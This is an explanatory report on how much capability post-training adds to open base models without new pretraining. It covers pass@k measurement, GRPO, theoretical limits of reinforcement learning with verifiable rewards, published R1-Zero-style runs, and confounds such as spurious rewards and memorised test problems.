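# How much capability post-training can add to open base models without new pretraining

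## What a base model is and how added capability is measured

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, usually on far less data, so that it follows instructions, answers questions and works through problems at length. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models.

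A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights and run it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose training data and code are also available. Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes its data recipe. Outside developers can change the weights of such a model but cannot repeat its pretraining.

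Few developers could afford to repeat pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power for GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and puts the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the original training run. Many more people can therefore improve a model than can create one, which would matter a good deal if the closed laboratories slowed down. In August 2026, the columnist Siegler described frontier development as more or less paused, though without any formal agreement, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes American open releases as voluntary, one-off events that nobody can plan around, so open developers might have to work with the base models already released.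 These are a respectable starting point. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026. How much further the released models could improve without new pretraining is an open question.

### What a base model does with a prompt

A base model continues text, so it responds to a question with whatever would plausibly come next, which may be the right answer, a wrong answer, or another question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, followed by explanations of the mistakes. A base model that has learned this pattern may respond to a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, which is a successful continuation of a textbook.

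Base models vary widely in how often they try to answer a question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six of them 500 competition mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer or just continued the text. When given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base, a very large Chinese model, tried to answer least often, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried every time. The DeepSeek and Llama models tried more often when the question was placed in a template, which is fixed wording that presents it as part of an exchange between a user and an assistant. All six models could solve some of the problems within eight attempts, before any reinforcement learning.

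In this report, a base model is a network after pretraining, including mid-training, and before any separate training to follow instructions or reason at length. Mid-training is a final stage of pretraining that many developers run on a smaller and better selection of text. That selection may include worked reasoning, so two base models may have seen very different amounts of it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mid-training data of Olmo-3-7B, which is public, contains synthetic reasoning traces, and that 83% of these traces open with the word "Okay". Liu and colleagues suspected from the behaviour of the Qwen models that their pretraining text already contained questions joined to answers.

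### Four ways to add capability, and a borderline case

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers to instructions. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher, usually a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A scaffold is software around the model that supplies tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks without changing the model's weights.

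All four are possible on a fixed base. "Fixed" here means that nobody pretrains a new base model, though the existing model's weights may still change.

Continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing base model on new text, is hard to classify as either pretraining or post-training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens of public code. With one attempt per problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, the largest GPT model solved none and its code-trained successor, Codex, solved 28.8%. Starting from the pretrained weights made training converge sooner but gave no better final result than starting without them, so nearly all of the gain came from the new text. Counting such a run as post-training would credit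 the old base with the gains from what amounts to a second pretraining, so such results should be reported separately. Continued pretraining was also the method that used the most compute in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, where further training on a cleaned body of scientific text took about a tenth of the original training compute.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Language models usually sample their output at random, so the same model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt does. The average pass@k over a set of problems is the model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

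Running exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of attempts at each problem (200 in their case, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. They then average the result over the problems. Take four attempts of which one is correct, and let k be 2. There are six possible pairs, three of them without the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. It is tempting to plug the observed success rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 44%. That shortcut is biased, and for k above 1 it comes out too low on average, because it allows the same failed attempt to turn up twice in a pair.

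The estimator assumes that attempts are independent draws from the model, and it is stable only when n is reasonably large relative to k (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2026). Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, also affects the score. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so a comparison at one temperature can favour either small or large k.

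Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves each one 2% of the time, while a trained model solves one 80% of the time and the other never.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 92% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model's score is twenty times the base model's. The base model overtakes it at the thirty-fifth attempt and is far ahead by 128, when its chance of having solved each of the two problems is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 0.92. The trained model never solves more than one of the two, however many attempts it gets. Both measurements are correct, but they suit different uses. A customer who wants one answer should choose the trained model, while someone with an easy and reliable way to check answers might prefer the base model.

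Pass@k is the score a model gets when an oracle picks out its best attempt, but real users seldom have such an oracle. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of HumanEval at the first attempt and 77.5% when the hidden tests chose among a hundred attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. In mathematics, a lucky guess can also count as a success, because the usual check covers only the final answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore read a sample of the solutions by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

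### Three meanings of "more capable"

A developer who reports that training made a model more capable may mean that it now solves most of the time problems it used to solve only occasionally, which pass@1 measures. The developer may also mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, which has to be shown with pass@k at large k. Or the model may have become useful on long tasks, where many steps must go right in a row.

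The trained model in the table became more reliable but lost coverage. Its rise from 2% to 80% on one problem is an example of elicitation, which means making reliable an ability that the base model already shows occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR ever does more than this. Yue and colleagues found that base models outperformed RLVR-trained models at large k, whereas *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The question is hard to settle partly because no finite number of failures can show that a model never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% will fail 128 attempts in a row slightly more than half the time, so a later success may be mistaken for a new ability.

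If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently, and cannot repair a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from this the length of task that a model completes with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s at one half, 99% accuracy per step gives about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of short questions, therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Calling such gains in reliability "elicitation" understates their importance.

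Real models break the assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% within fifteen turns. This was partly because models became more likely to make an error as earlier errors accumulated in the conversation. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. In a related test, DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base, managed more than a hundred.

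Davidson and colleagues tried to measure all kinds of gains on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the unimproved model would have needed to reach the same score. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. This figure applies only to those benchmarks, because a calculator doesn't improve a model's prose, whereas more pretraining tends to improve most abilities at once.

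### The starting point decides the size of the gain

The gain from post-training is the trained model's score minus the base model's score, and the base model's score can depend heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics benchmarks with four ways of prompting. It averaged 0% with the template that DeepSeek had used for its own reasoning model, 23.8% with four solved examples, 26.5% with Qwen's template, and 38.2% with the question alone. If training then raised the score to 50%, the reported gain could be 50, 26, 24 or 12 points, depending on the prompt used for the baseline. Liu and colleagues add that an ill-fitting template can destroy a model's reasoning ability at the outset and leave reinforcement learning to restore it, in which case some of the reported gain is ability the base model already had.

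The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that a small edit to the standing instructions of a tool-use benchmark improved Qwen3-4B's score by about as much as reinforcement learning usually does, or more. Published baselines do seem to be too low, which makes the gains from training look larger. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Chandak and colleagues rechecked seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning, and found that they had significantly underreported the models' scores before reinforcement learning.

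Wang and colleagues raised the baseline the most, by fixing only the first two tokens of the response and letting the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The researchers found this opening without an answer key, by picking the one after which the model's repeated attempts agreed most. To show that the effect came from the training data, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture and trained the model again. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% without the edit.

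RLVR appears to teach a model more than how to begin a solution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. When they also used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at roughly 4% of positions, they recovered 90.5% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from choices made later in the solution. Harder problems can't fully explain why this result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, whose openings also did about as well as reinforcement learning on an AIME exam. The two teams used different models, training problems and limits on response length (8,192 tokens for Zhang and colleagues,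 nearly four times that for Wang and colleagues), and any of these might explain the difference.

There are two defensible baselines for measuring added capability. Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without solved examples, so that only the training differed. For someone deciding whether to pay for post-training, a better baseline is the best score the base model can reach through prompting alone, because a good prompt costs almost nothing. The choice of baseline matters most when the model gets a single attempt. If a poor prompt cuts a base model's success rate on a problem from 4% to 2%, its pass@1 halves, but its pass@128 falls only from over 99% to 92%.

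## What theory says about the limits of learning from one's own attempts

RLVR trains a model only on its own attempts, so a model that never solves a problem has no success on that problem to learn from. How much this limits the model depends on how the training algorithm uses the attempts and on what the model can learn from other problems.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which uses fewer computing resources than an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO replaces this network's prediction with the model's average score over several attempts at the same problem.

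For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. DeepSeek's original version took the rewards from another neural network that judged the answers. In RLVR a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, which is how *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the algorithm. GRPO then computes the advantage of each answer, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

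A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over all the tokens:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A] − λ·KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. Increasing ρA makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Clipping removes any benefit from moving ρ further than ε from 1 in the favoured direction, which keeps a single step small. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

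Suppose a group has 16 answers and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same is true if all 16 are correct, so the model learns from a problem only when the group contains both correct and wrong answers.

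Sampling more answers per prompt makes it less likely that all of them are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. DeepSeek used 64 samples per prompt.

### The argument that training stays within the base model's range

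*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to prove that the support of an RLVR-trained model, meaning the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero, always lies inside that of its base model. Training starts from the base model, so if the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, the model can't write that answer before the first update. The update uses only answers that the model has written, so the missing answer still has zero probability afterwards, and the same is true of every later update. It follows that, with unlimited attempts for both models, the trained model can't solve any problem that the base model can't.

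No ordinary language model meets the starting condition, because its last step is a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero. The model can therefore produce any token at any point, and so any finite string, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the claim about unlimited attempts true but uninformative, since with unlimited attempts both models would solve every problem, and so would a program that typed at random.

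Another weak step in the proof is the inference that the missing answer's probability does not change because that answer contributes nothing to the update. This would be reasonable if the model stored a separate number for each possible answer, but in a neural network all answers depend on the same weights. Making one answer more likely therefore changes the probability of others, including answers the model has never written. Otherwise, nothing learned on one problem would carry over to the next.

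Wu and colleagues therefore offer a more practical version, in which an answer counts as within reach only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. For an answer that the base model gives with probability τ or less, they show that its probability after an update, π′, satisfies

π′ ≤ γ + (1 − γ)·e^β·(τ + √(2δ))

where γ is the share of probability set aside for deliberate exploration, β is how strongly the reward shifts the model, and δ is the most that the model may have drifted from the base beforehand, measured by KL divergence. They conclude that answers outside the base model's practical reach remain negligible unless γ or τ is large. The formula does not support so strong a conclusion. Take an answer with a probability of one in 10,000, no exploration, a reward effect of zero, and a drift of just 0.01, which is very little for a whole answer. The bound is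 then 14%. An upper bound of 14% doesn't mean that training will raise the answer that far, but it hardly rules out a large increase. Some training runs also drop the KL penalty, so nothing explicitly limits δ.

The paper also describes ideal training, which raises reward while keeping the model as close as possible to the base model. Such training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. In the extreme case, it removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. A base model that solves a problem by algebra 1.5% of the time and by geometry 0.5% of the time would then use algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%. It would neither gain nor lose a method. In a revised version of the paper, Wu and colleagues prove that such training cannot lower pass@k for any number of attempts. The coverage losses that Yue and colleagues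 measured must therefore come from something the ideal leaves out, such as the small number of samples or interference between problems that share weights.

The remaining limit is how many attempts a developer can afford. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer only about 1.6% of the time, so it takes about 63 groups on average to get one success. If the model solves it once in a million attempts, one success takes a million attempts on average. Paying for a hundred times as many attempts lets a developer reach solutions that are a hundred times rarer.

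### Building hard problems out of easier steps

Making a model more reliable at each step may be a more efficient way to reach rare solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* that a model often fails a long problem because it can't get every step right in a row, even though it can do each one. If the steps succeed independently, a model with a 50% success rate on each step completes ten in a row about 0.1% of the time. Raising the rate to 90% per step increases that to about 35%.

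| Accuracy on each step | Success on all ten steps | Groups of 16 with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 80% | 11% | 84% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% |

If a developer trains the model in the first row directly on ten-step problems, more than 98% of the groups give no useful signal. The same model gets one-step problems right half the time, so almost every group of 16 contains both correct and wrong answers, which it can learn from. The developer can therefore train on one-step problems first to improve the individual steps. Because the model uses the same weights for ten-step problems, its success rate on those rises too, even though it hasn't seen any of them. By the time each step is 80% reliable, most groups of ten-step problems contain a success, and the developer can train on those problems directly. A training set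 that mixes easy and hard problems may have the same effect without anyone planning it.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the first half of this process, in which training on single steps improves performance on longer problems. They invented four systems of calculation so that the models were unlikely to have seen the problems before. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, so moving forward by "ad" (3) and then back by "ef" (33) equals moving back by "ec" (30). The others involve the rotors of a cipher machine, knitting patterns and the turns of a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems with one operation each, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

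Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on their separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that practice on short problems can make longer ones solvable. It also shows why a support theorem about whole answers is a poor guide to what training can do, because the models never wrote a solution to a longer problem during training.

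Wang, Li and colleagues go further and call the result a new capability, though whether it is one depends partly on the definition. They treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times in a row. But in their worked example, a model with a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so it would have a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts. One could also call the result elicitation, on the grounds that the model could already produce the solutions, but rarely. For a user, the difference between success rates of 0.24% and 60% matters much more than the name.

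Other features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. At least five of the six models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they were not base models. The average reward on single operations started near zero, and some of the early improvement may have come from learning the notation or the answer format. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered, although the Qwen models mostly avoided this. Perhaps most important, each test problem listed the operations to carry out, whereas much of the work in a difficult proof is finding the steps.

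Composition does not help with a step that the model almost never gets right. If nine steps each succeed 90% of the time and the tenth succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the model solves the whole problem about 0.004% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise the success rate only to 0.01%. Training on easier tasks helps only if someone can find ones that improve the tenth step and have answers a program can check.

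### How much information an attempt carries

Another way to estimate the limits of reinforcement learning is to count the information in its rewards. Thinking Machines Lab's article *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) does this for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Each update multiplies the direction in weight space that would make an attempt more likely by that attempt's advantage. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so only the advantage carries information about whether the answer was right. One attempt can therefore supply no more of this information than its advantage contains. If the reward is either 0 or 1, that is at most about one bit, the information in a yes or no.

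A pass-or-fail result carries less than one bit on a hard problem, because a predictable outcome carries little information. It carries a full bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time and 0.011 bits when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. At a 0.1% success rate, a thousand attempts yield about 11 bits in total. If the model always fails, as in the all-wrong group, the attempts yield no information.

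In supervised training, including distillation from a teacher's written answers, every token of the example provides information about what the model should have written. Thinking Machines Lab estimates this at about one bit per token, so a thousand-token solution might carry a thousand bits. This is an upper estimate, since it counts everything needed to memorise the text, including the teacher's choice of words. Even so, supervised training provides far more information per example than reinforcement learning does per attempt, and the gap grows as attempts get longer. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a single attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still end in one reward.

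Because each attempt provides at most one bit of information, the totals are small. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The company estimates that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, used 5.3 million attempts, which gives 5.3 million bits. Pretraining, by comparison, uses tens of trillions of tokens.

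If reinforcement learning absorbs so little information, a very small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest possible LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B adds about 3 million trainable weights to 8 billion frozen ones. With it, reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well as when all the weights could change. This result is consistent with the estimate of one bit per attempt but does not confirm it, because 3 million weights could store far more than 320,000 bits.

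Even this small amount of information can make a large difference to performance, because bits measure how many possibilities the training can tell apart. Ten bits are enough to pick one method out of 1,024. If that method raises the accuracy of each step from 50% to 90%, success on a ten-step problem rises more than 350-fold. So the small number of bits doesn't prove that training can only bring out what the base model already contains. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes that as a common argument and treats the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling in light of it. The estimate also applies only to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end. DeepSeek has tried scoring each step of the reasoning, which gives more information per attempt.

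Reinforcement learning on a fixed base is much better suited to making existing skills reliable than to filling gaps in what the model knows. Suppose a model has to learn a seven-digit number that appears nowhere in its pretraining text. Guessing at random, it would need about ten million attempts to get the number right once, and no easier version of the task would help unless the checker gave credit for individual digits. A single sentence containing the number would supply all 23 bits of information at once. To fill such gaps, a developer will usually need new text, a teacher model, or a tool that can look up the answer.

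## Reinforcement learning runs repeated on open base models

The best-known attempt to improve a base model by reinforcement learning alone is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training raised its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other groups have since tried the method on other base models, but some of their reported gains are much smaller on closer inspection.

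### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. A short template required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Programs scored each attempt at a mathematics, coding or logic problem, with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags.

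GRPO ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the final AIME score further, to 86.7%. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain came from allowing longer responses.

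The run took 512 Nvidia H800 processors about 198 hours. DeepSeek counts this as 101,000 GPU-hours and puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure covers a single successful run and excludes the base model's pretraining and DeepSeek's earlier trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older processors.

The starting score of 15.6% probably understates what other methods could get from the base model. DeepSeek-V3, the conventional assistant that the company made from the same base, scored 39.2% on the same exam, so a different kind of post-training achieved a gain more than a third as large as R1-Zero's. R1-Zero still scored almost twice as high as V3.

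Memorised answers are another possible source of the gain, because the base model's pretraining text runs to July 2024, some months after the exam. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by deleting any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million documents in mathematics alone. DeepSeek concedes that such a filter can't catch paraphrased questions. It also took its mathematics problems for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023.

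A better check is a test that did not exist when pretraining ended, such as China's 2024 national high school olympiad. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 43.2% on it and R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, scored 78.8%. The gap was 36 points, compared with 41 on the AIME. On programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, V3 scored 36.2% and R1 65.9%. R1 had supervised training as well as reinforcement learning, so these results don't isolate the latter's effect, but they make it unlikely that memorised questions account for much of the improvement on this base.

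### Other developers' runs

Outside groups quickly tried the method on smaller open models. TinyZero used small Qwen models and a number puzzle called Countdown, and SimpleRL-Zoo covered ten base models from several families. Another group modified GRPO to create DAPO. According to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), DAPO's developers reported beating R1-Zero on the AIME in half as many steps, while plain GRPO scored far lower and collapsed. The R1-Zero in that comparison was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by the same recipe, so the result does not show that DAPO matched the full-size model's 77.9%. It does suggest that outside developers could improve on DeepSeek's algorithm when they had a comparable base model.

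The method also works on a larger base model than DeepSeek's. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained Ant Group's Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, on 320 Nvidia H200 processors. They began with reinforcement learning on easier problems and moved on to harder ones, while raising the limit on response length in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. They then collected the trained model's shortest correct solutions, cut out the redundant parts, fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The model did not learn from human-written solutions or a stronger teacher, although in the later stages they used another company's model, Qwen3-Next-80B, to check whether its answers matched the reference answers.

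| Run | Base model | Training problems | Steps or hardware | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | Mathematics, coding and logic | 10,400 steps, 101,000 GPU-hours | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Ring-2.5-flash-Zero, first stage | Ling-2.5-flash-Base, 104 billion | Easier, then harder problems | 320 H200 processors | not given | 71.2% |
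| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage | Ling-2.5-1T-Base, 1 trillion | Easier, then harder problems | 320 H200 processors | not given | 89.1% |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, second stage | the same | the same approach | 320 H200 processors | not given | 93.5% |

The main results of *Ring-Zero* don't include scores for the base models before reinforcement learning, so they show how well the trained models perform but not how much the training added. On the 2026 AIME, which took place months before the paper appeared, the larger model scored 84.2% after the first stage and 92.5% after the second. GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 98.3%. The gap was wider on a harder competition from February 2026, where the larger model scored 78.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.7%.

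These runs are also fragile. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and update the weights with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In Tang and colleagues' tests on the smaller Ling model, these differences built up until training collapsed, within about 800 steps under the standard method. They fixed this by using the training program's probability in the update. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model also caused a collapse. A failed replication may therefore be due more to the software than to the base model.

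### Rewards that ignore the right answer

When a model improves after training with correct rewards, researchers usually take this as evidence that it learned from those rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The gains on MATH-500 were as follows.

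| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 | 47% |
| Chance | 21.4 | 74% |
| A match with an incorrect answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 | 89% |
| A match with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |

Random rewards gave a Qwen model almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. It is therefore hard to learn anything from a paper that tests a new training method only on this model and reports a gain of 15 or 20 points, because random rewards might have done as well. Shao and colleagues found that rewards that worked on Qwen often produced no gain on Llama 3 or OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public.

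It is surprising that random rewards have any consistent effect, because they make a token as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one, so the pushes up and down should cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen past the clipping limit, clipping blocks pushes that would move it further but not those that would move it back. Clipping therefore draws each token back towards its old probability.

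A token that was already very likely meets no resistance as its probability rises. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 meets resistance above 0.6 and below 0.4, so it stays roughly where it was. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can rise freely but still meets resistance below 0.68. Random rewards would therefore make the model more confident in whatever it already tended to write.

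One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math is to reason by writing code without running it. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code reasoning from 65% to over 90%. If the model is more accurate when it reasons in code, doing so more often will raise its score. A model that doesn't tend to reason in code, or does it badly, would gain nothing from the same training.

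*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes work that disputes this explanation. That work finds the clipping effect too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. In each account, the useful behaviour must have come from the base model, because random rewards contain no information about mathematics.

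### Memorised test problems

Alternatively, the useful behaviour may have been remembering the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the first part of each test problem and had them continue it. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

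The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2% of those on LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that the older tests were in its training text, because ordinary skill at mathematics does not let a model guess the exact wording of half a question, and the ability disappears on tests published after the model.

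Showing that the model has seen the problems is not enough to show that training brought the memories back. To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen before, with up to 20 operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten. The exact answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward of the usual all-or-nothing kind. They gave partial credit instead. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is

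r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.4 when the truth is 100 would earn about 0.8.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its typical reward was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no improvement. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorised problems, not the model's strength in mathematics, explain the gains from random rewards on MATH-500.

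The experiment supports part of this conclusion. It shows that correct rewards can teach Qwen something on problems it has never seen, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations for the random-reward gains. Besides being new to the model, long arithmetic problems allow less choice of method than competition mathematics, so a shift in the model's habits has less room to help. The reward was also different. Because of these differences, gains from better habits might have disappeared along with gains from memory.

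A later experiment shows that random rewards can help even when the training problems contain nothing for the model to remember. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo 2 on questions made of random tokens, with rewards assigned by chance. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% within 500 steps. Results were very different when the model saw only the random tokens. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

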